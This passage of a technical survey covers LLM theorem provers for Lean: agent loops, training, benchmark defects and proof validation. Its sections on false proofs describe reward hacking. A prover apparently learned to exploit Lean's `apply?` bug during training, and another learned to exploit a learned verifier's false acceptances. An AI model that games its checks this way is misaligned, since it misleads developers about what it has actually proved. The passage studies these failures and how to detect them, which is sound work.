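Reasoning more on each turn also helped. With Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort, h1 solved 89 of the 100 Putnam problems at an average cost of $20.63. At high effort, it solved 99 at an average cost of $5.34, with far fewer calls to Lean. Requena and colleagues had found that a larger reasoning budget for Opus 4.5 helped as much as doubling the number of rounds, and cost less. These results suggest that longer reasoning with less frequent checks works better, at least for recent models whose mistakes are expensive to repair.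 One user had argued for the reverse in the discussion of Kimina-Prover.

### Leanstral 1.5: a model trained for the loop

Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5, released in July 2026, to work in such loops, much as ByteDance had trained the agent in Seed-Prover 1.5. The training covered revising rejected proofs and working like a programmer, by editing files, running commands and querying Lean's language server for goals and errors. When the model's context fills up, it continues from a condensed version of it.

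In Mistral's test of different token limits, the model solved more PutnamBench problems as the limit increased, going from 44 to 587. Each doubling of the limit added about 100 solved problems up to one million tokens and about 47 after that. Some slowdown was inevitable, because only 179 problems were still unsolved at one million tokens. Mistral puts the cost at about $4 per problem.

The model can also sustain a long task. It proved that insertion and deletion in a self-balancing search tree take a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the tree's size. The proof took 2.7 million tokens, and the model condensed its context 22 times.

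Mistral doesn't give scores for the same model without this training, so the training's benefit is unclear. Moalla and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. In h1, Leanstral was the cheapest of three models for solving up to 72 of the 100 Putnam problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro eventually solved 99. On FATE-X, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which uses about twice as many parameters per token as Leanstral, solved 43 problems in h1, while Mistral reports 34 for Leanstral in its own setup. Special training seems to make a small model cheap to use on easier problems, but larger general-purpose models can still solve more.

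### Limits of the comparisons

The developers of the leading general-purpose models don't disclose their training data, so a model may have seen the answers. They may also have trained it on Lean with compiler feedback, as Mistral did. The h1 results show that people building a prover no longer have to do this training themselves, but the model may still need it.

Moalla and colleagues also chose the baselines and built the system they tested. They reran AxProverBase and Claude Code, but relied on published figures for most of the workflows, whose developers count costs in different ways. They improved h1's instructions after watching it fail, which they couldn't do for systems they didn't run. Most of their results come from single runs.

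Some of the comparisons also favor h1. Moalla and colleagues say that h1 matched OpenGauss, a workflow that guides Claude Code through planning and review, because each solved eight FormalQualBench problems with Opus 4.6. But eight was h1's best result in four runs, and its average was 6.75. They also say that h1 overtook MerLean after switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but concede that MerLean would probably have improved with the newer model too.

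The evidence for simple loops is strongest on competition problems, where h1 matched Goedel-Architect with nearly the same model at a similar or lower cost. It is weaker on research problems because the samples are small and both exceptions come from research or qualifying-exam problems. All the comparisons use theorems that someone had already stated in Lean.

### Very large Lean proofs

h1 keeps each proof in one file, and its longest accepted file, a proof of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem in topology, has 7,124 lines. Larger projects need many files and agents that can share results. Moalla and colleagues cite two from 2026, a project to formalize entire textbooks and Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Their source for the second is Anthropic's own blog post, and they don't mention an independent check, so it is best treated as a company claim. They also refer to OpenAI's announced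 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, for which about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. They don't say whether Lean checked that argument, so it shows the scale at which agents can now work together, but it can't be counted as a Lean proof on this evidence.

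## When Lean accepts a proof that should not count

All these provers rely on Lean's verdict to decide which proofs count, and most are also trained on it. But Lean's kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes its formal statement. The software around the kernel can report success when no complete proof exists, and the formal statement may not express the intended problem. During training, developers may also replace some of Lean's checks with a faster model that predicts the verdict and is sometimes wrong.

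### The `apply?` flaw

Lean's `apply?` command searches the library for theorems that fit the current goal, and is meant for people who are still writing a proof. It suggests theorems and temporarily closes the goal, as `sorry` does, so a proof that still contains it is incomplete. Kripner and colleagues found `apply?` in two of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published proofs of Putnam problems.

Lean normally warns that such a theorem depends on `sorry`. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) trace the missing warning to a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0. `apply?` closed the goal with the kind of placeholder that Lean itself inserts after an error. If the proof also mixed up universe levels, which Lean uses to rank types by size, Lean printed no warning. The file appeared to pass, although the theorem had not gone through the ordinary kernel check. Ammanamanchi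 and colleagues count at least three affected proofs among DeepSeek's claimed results, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench.

The flaw may also explain why DeepSeek's small model solved some Putnam problems that the large one missed, often using facts about the sizes of sets. Kripner and colleagues suggest that the small model learned to exploit `apply?` during reinforcement learning and the large one didn't. Bodla and Yang (2026) write in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* that DeepSeek's own report links the flaw to facts of this kind.

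A false proof that Lean accepts receives the same reward as a real one, and it may affect training more. On a problem the model can't otherwise solve, it may be the only accepted attempt in its group. GRPO gives a lone success its largest advantage, which implies that training reinforces false proofs most strongly on the hardest problems, though none of these studies measured this. Expert iteration has a similar weakness because it adds false proofs to the training set as correct ones.

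Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and LeanTree, the software by Kripner and colleagues, now bans `apply?` by default. But many provers and benchmarks still use older versions of Lean.

### An audit of every accepted proof

Bodla and Yang looked for false proofs systematically. They tested three small provers on four benchmarks with Lean 4.15.0 and ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled. This command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. An incomplete proof depends on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, even if the word `sorry` does not appear in the file.

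All the false proofs they found came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2's small model on PutnamBench. Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover had none.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | False proofs | Problems solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

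With whole-proof sampling, the extra 96 attempts appeared to solve five more problems, but the audited total rose by only one. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model appeared to solve more problems than the small Goedel-Prover-V2, 44 to 36, but the audit reduced its total to 25 and left Goedel-Prover-V2's at 36.

One false proof concerns a 1997 problem about towers of powers of 2. For the induction step, the model wrapped a series of tactics in `try`, so that Lean would carry on if they failed, and put `apply?` near the end. When Bodla and Yang removed `apply?`, the proof no longer compiled.

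The tree in this system contains plans in ordinary language, and the model still writes whole proofs, so the table doesn't compare stepwise search with whole-proof generation. Tree search produced more false proofs than sampling, but also more real ones. With 128 attempts, the false share was 43% for tree search and 44% for sampling. Bodla and Yang don't attribute the false proofs to the search. The search could still add to them, because a plan's score rises when proofs based on it compile, and the system tries higher-scoring plans more often.

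### Statements that miss the intended problem

A valid proof can also prove the wrong statement. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on Formal Conjectures, a collection of research problems in Lean, and h1 produced short disproofs of several entries whose Lean statements didn't match the intended problems.

One entry was a version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is still open. The conjecture says that every smooth four-dimensional space that is homotopy equivalent to a four-dimensional sphere, a loose form of equivalence, is also equivalent to it as a smooth space. The Lean statement left out the hypothesis that the space is Hausdorff, meaning that any two distinct points have neighborhoods that don't overlap. A line with two copies of its origin is not Hausdorff, because every neighborhood of one copy overlaps every neighborhood of the other. Mathematicians normally take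 this condition for granted, but without it the statement has counterexamples. A later correction to the collection added the hypothesis and a Lean counterexample to the old version.

Another entry, about the smallest triangle formed by a set of points, used signed area, which can be negative, and allowed the same point to serve as two corners. A different entry required a single number as the answer for every N, although the true answer depends on N.

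Problems that ask for an answer can be misleading even when the mathematics is right. If a prover may fill in the answer as a definition, it can define the answer to be the very quantity in question. Here is how that would look if the running example asked for the value of a² − b²:

```lean
-- the prover may fill in this definition; the intended answer is 3
noncomputable def answer (a b : ℝ) : ℝ := a ^ 2 - b ^ 2

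theorem find_value (a b : ℝ) (hsum : a + b = 3) (hdiff : a - b = 1) :
    a ^ 2 - b ^ 2 = answer a b := rfl
```

Lean accepts this because both sides are the same by definition. Moalla and colleagues don't count such proofs. They either fix the answer in advance or add conditions that rule them out, and they drop the problem if neither is possible.

Older benchmarks have many defects too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and found 4,833 possible faults. The checks confirmed 398 of them mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample or proving that the hypotheses contradict one another. Several versions contain the same problems, so these figures aren't error rates.

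Many of the warnings concern Lean's conventions for undefined operations. For instance, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers. An early problem in CombiBench, the combinatorics benchmark, had a related flaw. It required that no number smaller than N be a period of a certain sequence, but those numbers included 0, which is trivially a period of every sequence. No sequence could meet this condition, so any conclusion could be proved from it.

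False statements lower a prover's score, while weakened statements and those with contradictory hypotheses can raise it. Misstated theorems probably affect training less than the `apply?` flaw does, because their proofs are still valid Lean. But contradictory hypotheses reward a prover for finding the contradiction instead of solving the problem.

### A learned substitute for Lean

Checking proofs can take up a large part of training time. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026), 64 Lean processes took about 420 seconds to check each batch of 1,024 proofs, or 40% of the time for a training step. The researchers therefore trained two language models to predict Lean's response. The first predicts whether Lean will accept a proof. If it predicts acceptance, the second copies out the proof and inserts predictions of Lean's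 goals and error messages. The combined predictor accepts a proof only if both models do.

On 68,932 proofs from three public provers, the predictor matched Lean's verdict 87.8% of the time, compared with 59% for rejecting every proof. On one GPU, the predictor processed about 3.5 proofs per second, 4.2 times as many as the 64 Lean processes.

Milikic and colleagues then used it in GRPO training of a prover with eight billion parameters. Lean and the predictor worked on each batch at the same time. When the predictor finished, after about 90 seconds, the program kept the verdicts that Lean had already returned, about 43% of the total, and used predictions for most of the rest. These are the prover's scores on all 488 miniF2F problems after one pass through the training data, with Lean checking every final proof:

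| Source of the reward | pass@1 | pass@32 | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| Lean, 60-second limit per proof | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 seconds |
| Lean and predictions | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 seconds |
| Lean, 13-second limit per proof | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 seconds |
| Predictions alone | 59.0% | 70.7% | – |

Mixing in predictions cut the time per step by 31% with almost no change in pass@1, and a second run gave similar scores. Shortening Lean's time limit saved as much time but produced a weaker prover. One reason may be that training treats a timeout as a failure even when the proof is correct. When Milikic and colleagues gave Lean ten minutes to recheck 870 proofs that had timed out, it finished checking 797, of which 463 were correct.

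Training the predictor's two models and a smaller one for comparison took 740 GPU-hours, while using the predictor saved about 130 GPU-hours per prover run. A developer who trained all three from scratch would need about six such runs to recover that compute, though the finished models are now public.

The larger risk is that the prover learns to exploit the predictor's mistakes. At step 25, the predictor accepted 17.8% of the proofs that Lean would reject, and by step 250 it accepted 28.9%. Weaker predictors did much worse, even though Lean still supplied at least roughly a third of the verdicts. When the first model was used alone, its false acceptance rate rose from 37.0% to 74.1%. A much smaller model's rate rose from 87.6% to 99.6%, and the prover trained with it ended up worse than before, with a pass@1 of 48.4%. The scores in the table come from about step 170, so they don't show whether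 the best predictor would remain reliable over a much longer run.

### Checks on a finished proof

The simplest defence is to list a theorem's axioms, as Bodla and Yang did:

```lean
#print axioms diff_squares

-- a complete proof may depend on these three standard axioms:
--   [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
-- an incomplete proof also depends on sorryAx:
--   [propext, sorryAx, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
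```

The list also shows any axiom that the prover has added and any use of `native_decide`. This tactic proves a claim by running compiled code and trusting the result, so the kernel never checks the calculation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that bugs in this method have produced proofs of `False`. When Moalla and colleagues screened AxProverBase's accepted proofs from nine runs, they removed 35 for using `native_decide`. Those theorems may well be true, but accepting their proofs means trusting much more software than the kernel.

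An axiom list doesn't show whether the prover changed the theorem, so a validator also has to compare the finished statement with the original. Moalla and colleagues use SafeVerify for this, as follows:

1. The harness compiles the original statement in isolation and stores the result where the prover can't change it.
2. It compiles the submitted source code in a fresh environment with no network access.
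3. SafeVerify compares the two compiled files, checks that the target theorem is unchanged and uses only permitted axioms, and runs every new declaration through the kernel again.

SafeVerify can also accept a proof of the statement's negation, so h1 could settle a conjecture by proving or disproving it. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, makes similar checks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Comparator doesn't address the `apply?` bug. That seems doubtful, because Comparator checks both axioms and kernel acceptance, and an axiom check alone exposed the false proofs in Bodla and Yang's audit.

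Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend applying the strictest checks to the training reward as well as the final score. If developers validate only the final proofs, they keep false results out of their tables, but the prover can still learn to produce them.

No validator can check whether the original statement expresses the intended problem. Trying to disprove the statement can show that it is false, but not that it is easier than the intended problem. A surprisingly short proof or disproof of a famous problem is therefore a good reason for a person to reread the statement.

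### Stepwise and whole-proof provers

Stepwise provers are more exposed to false proofs than whole-proof systems, most clearly through the interface that runs single tactics. Kripner and colleagues traced 12 false proofs on miniF2F to the REPL's missing kernel check, all of them in this mode. In one, the prover had to show that x = 47/24. It assumed the opposite, then derived a contradiction by citing a proof that x = 47/24, but it left that proof blank. Lean rejects the same text when compiling it as a file, which is how whole-proof systems normally check their work.

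A later version of the REPL checks the entire unfinished proof after each tactic, but it can reject correct work when a proof splits into branches, because it treats the other branch as a gap. LeanTree avoids this by checking only what each new tactic adds. A stepwise prover can also avoid counting invalid proofs by compiling every finished proof as a file, as Kripner and colleagues did.

The other differences are inferences, because none of these studies compared the two designs directly. `apply?` could be wrongly counted as a success in either kind of prover, since it leaves no open goals. A stepwise prover that learns from proved subgoals, as Aristotle does, might also train on a falsely closed goal even if Lean later rejects the complete proof. A whole-proof system that learns only from Lean's check of the complete proof avoids that risk. Misstated theorems should affect both designs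 equally.

A learned predictor would probably be riskier in stepwise search, which needs the exact goals after each tactic as well as a verdict. Milikic and colleagues' second model predicted goals and messages that matched Lean's with a score of 0.97 out of 1 for correct proofs, but only 0.62 for incorrect ones. One wrongly predicted goal could misdirect every tactic that follows.

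## The designs compared on the same terms

Even when every accepted proof is sound, provers get very different amounts of information from the same check. This table lists what each of the main systems does with Lean's report, both while it works on a proof and during training:

| System | When Lean runs | What the model sees while proving | What enters training | What the system throws away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
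| BFS-Prover | After each tactic | The new proof state | Tactics from finished proofs, and rejected tactics as bad examples | The wording of errors |
| AlphaProof | After each tactic | The new goals | Tactics from finished proofs and disproofs, with the number still needed | Errors and failed searches |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1, Goedel-Prover | Once per proof | Nothing | Accepted proofs | Failed proofs and their errors |
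| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with RMaxTS | After each whole or resumed proof | The valid tactics before an error and the goal they leave | Verdicts, and proof states inserted into accepted proofs | The error message and everything after the error |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Once per proof | Nothing | Verdicts on proofs and subgoals | Failed proofs and their errors |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | After each proof and revision | The failed proof and its errors | Accepted proofs and revisions, and goals that failed proofs left open | The attempt, once revisions run out |
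| Kimina-Prover, April 2025 | Once per proof | Nothing | Verdicts | The text and line number of errors |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | When the model calls it, usually for one lemma | Lean's response to the lemma | The verdict on the theorem | Lemma verdicts, as a source of reward |
| Aristotle | After each search action, and on each list of lemma statements | New goals, errors in the statements, and which lemmas have proofs | Finished proofs, disproved states and states that resisted a long search | Apparently, the reason a lemma has no proof |
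| AxProverBase | After each proof | The latest failed proof, its errors and some notes | Nothing | Older attempts, apart from the notes |
| h1 | After each edit | Errors and open goals | Nothing | Whatever the summary between rounds leaves out |

Training generally uses less of Lean's feedback than proving does. Only BFS-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 train the model on information about where a proof failed. BFS-Prover uses rejected tactics, and Goedel-Prover-V2 uses revisions and extracted goals.

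### The false claim in each design

In the worked example, the model correctly proves a = 2, but its false claim that b = 2 leads to two errors. The designs would respond as follows:

- BFS-Prover and AlphaProof would run the claim as a single tactic, which Lean would reject, and continue from the state where a = 2 is already proved.
- DeepSeek-Prover-V1 and V2, the first Goedel-Prover and the April version of Kimina-Prover would discard the whole file, including the correct proof of a = 2. The next sample could repeat the same mistake.
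- DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 would cut the file at the false claim and continue from a = 2, with no record that b = 2 had failed.
- Goedel-Prover-V2 would read the failed file with both errors and write a complete new proof. It would have to work out that the second error results from the first. Kimina-Prover's later error-fixing mode works in much the same way.
- Seed-Prover 1.5 would send Lean the two claims as separate lemmas and save the first. If the agent disproved the second, the sketch model would revise the plan.
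- Aristotle would accept b = 2 as a well-formed lemma statement, and its search could then prove the negation.
- AxProverBase would rewrite the file, while h1 would change one line.

The stepwise provers catch the mistake immediately only if the tactic includes a proof of the claim. If the model writes only `have hb : b = 2`, Lean accepts the tactic and leaves b = 2 as a separate goal. BFS-Prover and AlphaProof could then keep trying to prove that goal, while Aristotle could refute it.

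### Why published scores rarely settle the question

Developers measure the budgets for these designs in different units. For whole-proof sampling, they count the proofs sampled. For best-first search, they multiply the number of searches by the number of states expanded in each search and the number of tactics tried per state. For agents, they limit tokens, dollars or time.

Yuan and colleagues tested systems with all these kinds of budget on MathAdv, their benchmark of advanced mathematics. InternLM2.5-StepProver, a stepwise prover, scored 10.3% with a limit of 32 tactics at each of 100 steps, or 3,200 tactics per problem. One version of the first Goedel-Prover scored 10.6% with 32 whole proofs per problem. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.4, scored 14.1% with a single attempt of up to ten minutes. These scores don't show which design makes better use of Lean.

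RMaxTS also seems to have a much larger advantage in MathAdv than in DeepSeek's own tests. In MathAdv, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 scored 16.6% with RMaxTS and 11.3% with 128 independent proofs. But RMaxTS may have had a far larger budget, because its settings list 128 samples per problem and a repeat count of 16.

A rough conversion is possible for BFS-Prover and the small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 because both have about seven billion parameters, so generating a token takes about the same compute. DeepSeek measured the length of V2's attempts. The other lengths and times are assumptions: ten tokens per tactic, a tenth of a second for Lean to run a tactic, and ten seconds to check a whole proof, as in the first Goedel-Prover's training.

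| | BFS-Prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Published budget per problem | 2,048 searches × 600 states × 2 tactics | 32 proofs |
| Tokens per output | 10 | 4,489 |
| Tokens written | 24.6 million | 0.14 million |
| Processor time for Lean | 68 hours | 5 minutes |
| miniF2F score | 70.8% | 75.6% |

On these assumptions, BFS-Prover's limit allows about 170 times as much text. The real difference is smaller because a search stops when it finds a proof, and the last few points on any such curve take most of the budget. The comparison is weak evidence about the value of checking every step, because DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a later model that learned partly from a 671-billion-parameter model, and its training could account for the whole difference.

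Scores also depend on software versions. Bodla and Yang cite a test by Gu and colleagues in which the larger Goedel-Prover-V2, given the same number of attempts each time, scored 90% on miniF2F with a library version from the Lean 4.9 period and 80% with one from the 4.19 period. This ten-point difference is larger than most of the gains that developers attribute to search or repair, so studies that run the competing methods in one environment provide more useful evidence.

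### Showing the model the proof state

Kripner and colleagues tested how proof states affect the performance of Llemma-7B, an open mathematical model from 2023. The model made ten attempts at each miniF2F problem, writing up to 25 tactics one at a time, without a search tree. It solved 18.4% of the problems when it received Lean's proof state before each tactic, and 5.3% when it didn't. When it wrote the whole proof at once, it solved 9.6%. These are averages over five runs, each with a standard deviation below one point.

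Writing one tactic at a time was therefore worse than writing the whole proof when the model couldn't see the proof state, but better when it could. If a rollout could also replace a tactic that Lean rejected, some of the gain came from filtering out errors rather than from reading the state.

Llemma is also weak by current standards and does little reasoning before it writes. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 had learned to predict proof states, and removing those states from its prompts lowered its score by only 1.6 points at the largest budget DeepSeek tested in this comparison. Seeing the proof state probably helps less as a model gets better at working it out.

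### Showing the model the errors

Yuan and colleagues tested error messages on 320 Lean statements from MathAdv. They fixed the total number of proofs a model could write and compared independent attempts with attempts of up to three turns, in which the model read Lean's errors after each failure. Converted from percentages, the results are:

| Model | Independent proofs | With error messages |
|---|---|---|
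| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16 solved | 24 solved |
| GPT-5.4 | 29 solved | 44 solved |

The scores for independent proofs match the paper's results with 16 attempts per problem. With 32 attempts, GPT-5.4 solved only 34 problems, so reading Lean's error messages helped more than doubling the number of independent attempts did.

Lean's messages mainly helped the models fix syntax and other local mistakes. The remaining failures tended to involve unsolved goals, misapplied theorems and mismatched types. AxProverBase's developers saw a similar pattern. GPT-5.4's gains came from seven of the 13 mathematical areas, and it solved no additional problems in calculus, combinatorics or linear algebra.

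Codex, which can also search the library and inspect files, solved 45 problems, only one more than the three-turn loop. It solved 21 that GPT-5.4 had failed to solve without an agent, so it must also have failed on several that GPT-5.4 had solved. Only seven of its proofs contained a chain of three or more intermediate results. Yuan and colleagues conclude that such agents help most when the model can find the main idea and the difficulty is writing it in Lean.

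### Saving samples with a search over plans

A prover can also search without showing the model any of Lean's messages. In the system that Bodla and Yang built, one model has three jobs. It proposes the next step of a plan in ordinary language, rates each proposed step out of 100, and writes complete Lean proofs that follow the plan. A search has four rounds with four proposed steps in each, and the budget determines how many proofs the model writes per step. The score of a step is

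score = rating/100 + share of its proofs that Lean accepts.

The program passes this score up to the earlier steps of the plan. It then extends the plans with the best average scores, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. These are the results on miniF2F, averaged over five runs:

| Proofs per problem | Goedel-Prover-V2 8B, sampling | Goedel-Prover-V2 8B, plan search | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, sampling | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, plan search |
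|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.4% | 84.2% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 85.6% | 76.3% | 79.3% |
| 128 | 83.9% | 86.3% | 77.5% | 81.4% |
| 256 | 84.7% | 87.1% | 78.2% | 82.6% |

With 32 proofs, Goedel's plan search scored higher than sampling with 128 and almost as high as sampling with 256. DeepSeek's plan search needed about a quarter as many proofs as sampling. On PutnamBench, Goedel solved 26 problems with 32 proofs guided by a plan, 18 with 32 independent proofs, and 22 with 128 independent proofs. Proofs that followed a plan were also shorter, so the search generated 35% less text than sampling for the same number of proofs.

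It isn't clear that Lean's verdict contributed to these savings. The second term of the score stays at zero until Lean accepts a complete proof of the theorem, and by then the problem is solved, so only the model's own ratings guide the search. DeepSeek rewarded new proof states in RMaxTS to avoid the same difficulty. The savings therefore seem to come from planning over several rounds. When the model proposed all 16 steps in a single round, it scored 82.1%, no better than sampling. However, removing Lean's term lowered Goedel's score from 84.2% to 81.6%, a drop that the formula doesn't explain.

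Bodla and Yang also ran Prover Agent, which does show the model Lean's errors, with a budget of 260 proofs. It scored 86.2% with Goedel and 81.7% with DeepSeek, better than sampling and about a point below plan search. Prover Agent and plan search also differ in how they organize their work, so the gap between them doesn't show that the errors were unhelpful.

### Deciding which failed proof to repair

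A prover that uses Lean's error messages still needs a way to select which failed proof to work on. In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, Liu, Yu and He (2026) studied this choice on theorems from seven real Lean projects, where proofs often depend on the project's own definitions and lemmas. For one theorem, they took ten failed proofs and tried to repair each five times, with up to 32 revisions per try. Some of the failed proofs usually led to a correct proof within a few revisions, while others rarely did.

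Their system works as follows:

1. A program tries some standard tactics. If they prove the theorem, no model is needed.
2. GPT-5-mini and the small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 each write a proof.
3. If both proofs fail, GPT-5-mini compares them, along with their errors, and picks the more promising one.
4. GPT-5-mini revises that proof using Lean's errors. If the revision also fails, the model compares it with the current proof and keeps whichever looks better.
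5. After several rejected revisions in a row, the system starts again with two new proofs.

With about 25 model calls per theorem, the system scored 12.8 percentage points above the average of the two models when each made 32 independent attempts. Even without the standard tactics, it proved 60.7% of the theorems, compared with 49.8% for GPT-5-mini and 51.7% for DeepSeek.

Part of that gain comes from using two models, since pooling their independent proofs did better than either model alone. When Liu and colleagues replaced the comparisons with random choices, the score fell only from 59.3% to 57.2% at about the same cost, so choosing the right proof to repair seems to add about two percentage points. Repair itself contributed more, since the system solved 30% of the theorems it proved by revising a failed proof.

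The comparisons also suggest that revision often makes a proof worse, since the judge rejected about half of the revisions in searches that eventually succeeded. The judge can make mistakes, but this result fits the earlier finding that repeated repair without a choice of starting point can do worse than sampling.

### Branching or continuing

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) compared tree search with a plain agent on verified programming, in which a model writes a program from a specification and proves in Lean that the program meets it. A plain GPT-5.4 agent with Mathlib search and up to 50 model calls solved 95.0% of 423 tasks.

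Yao then built two systems in which a parent agent directs others. One searches by branching from partial proofs, much as RMaxTS does. The other branches from an agent's entire working context, which can include its earlier attempts and what it learned from them. The context-based search solved a wider range of medium-difficulty tasks than the plain agent and used fewer tokens. The plain agent did better on the hardest tasks, which Yao attributes to uninterrupted work. The plain agent left only about 21 tasks unsolved, so there is little room on this benchmark for search to show a larger advantage.

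### Agreements, conflicts and the effect of the model

Kripner et al. and Yuan et al. both found that a fixed model solves more problems when it receives Lean's proof states or error messages. The results of Liu et al. suggest the same, though their baselines also differ in other ways.

The studies also agree that interrupting a productive attempt hurts performance. Liu and colleagues' system proved 48% of a set of Mathlib theorems when it restarted after a twelfth of its revision limit without progress, and 60% when it waited for a quarter. This fits Yao's result on hard tasks and the success of h1's long attempts.

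The studies conflict on how much a program should control the search. Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that used the same two models but chose for itself whether to write a new proof or repair an old one, and it did worse than their fixed procedure on all seven projects. But Yao's plain agent beat the tree searches on the hardest tasks, and h1 roughly matched more elaborate workflows. The models may explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini with low reasoning effort and Yao used the much stronger GPT-5.4. A weaker model may need a program to stop it from pursuing a bad proof.

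Differences between models are often as large as the effect of feedback. On MathAdv, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems without error feedback, while DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 24 with it. In Bodla and Yang's tests, Goedel scored higher with 32 independent proofs than DeepSeek did with plan search and 128 proofs. Changing only the model that rated Goedel's plans also had a large effect. When DeepSeek rated them instead of Goedel, the score at 32 proofs rose from 84.2% to 86.1%, about as much as plan search had added to sampling. With Kimina-Prover rating them, it fell to 82.7%.

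### When each design has the advantage

The best interval between checks depends on the strength of the model and the cost of a Lean call. The earlier calculation for a 20-step proof can show how these interact. Suppose that every call costs the same however much Lean checks, and measure that cost in generated steps, so that a cost of 2 means that one call takes as much as writing two steps. The cheapest option is then:

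| Chance that a step is right | Check every step if a call costs | Check five-step lemmas if a call costs | Check only whole proofs if a call costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | less than 2.8 | more than 2.8 | never cheapest |
| 95% | less than 0.3 | 0.3 to 13 | more than 13 |
| 99% | less than 0.05 | 0.05 to 1.1 | more than 1.1 |

Frequent checks therefore suit weak models and fast Lean calls, while strong models can write more between checks. The thresholds are only illustrative because they rest on the same simple assumptions as before. They also depend on how long a step takes to write. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before each edit, so a call to Lean adds relatively little time. This may be why compiling after every edit is practical even for strong agents such as h1. h1 also keeps the rest of the file after a failure, whereas the calculation assumes that the model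 rewrites everything in the rejected piece.

Checking a proof in smaller pieces helps more as the proof gets longer. If 95% of steps are right, a whole-proof model writes an average of 56 steps for each successful 20-step proof, but about 16,900 for each successful 100-step proof. If Lean checks the longer proof in five-step lemmas, the average is about 129, provided that the model has found the right lemmas. Whole-proof sampling is simple and easy to run in parallel, which suits short proofs, but for long proofs a prover needs some way to keep what Lean has already accepted, whether as lemmas or as a file it can edit.

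A repair loop also needs a model that can use feedback in its prompt. When Yuan and colleagues added short plain-language hints to the prompts, two general-purpose DeepSeek models solved more problems, but two versions of the first Goedel-Prover solved far fewer. Those Goedel models were trained to write proofs from a fixed kind of prompt. For such models, sampling or an external tree search may be safer than adding feedback to the prompt.

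Error messages and search tools are most valuable when the model doesn't know the library and often gets names wrong. But giving the model the library's definitions may help more than improving the search. On a benchmark of college physics, Bodla and Yang gave Goedel the source text of the physics library it needed, and its score with 16 independent proof attempts rose from 10.0% to 15.0%. Plan search without that text reached 12.0%, and using both gave 16.5%.
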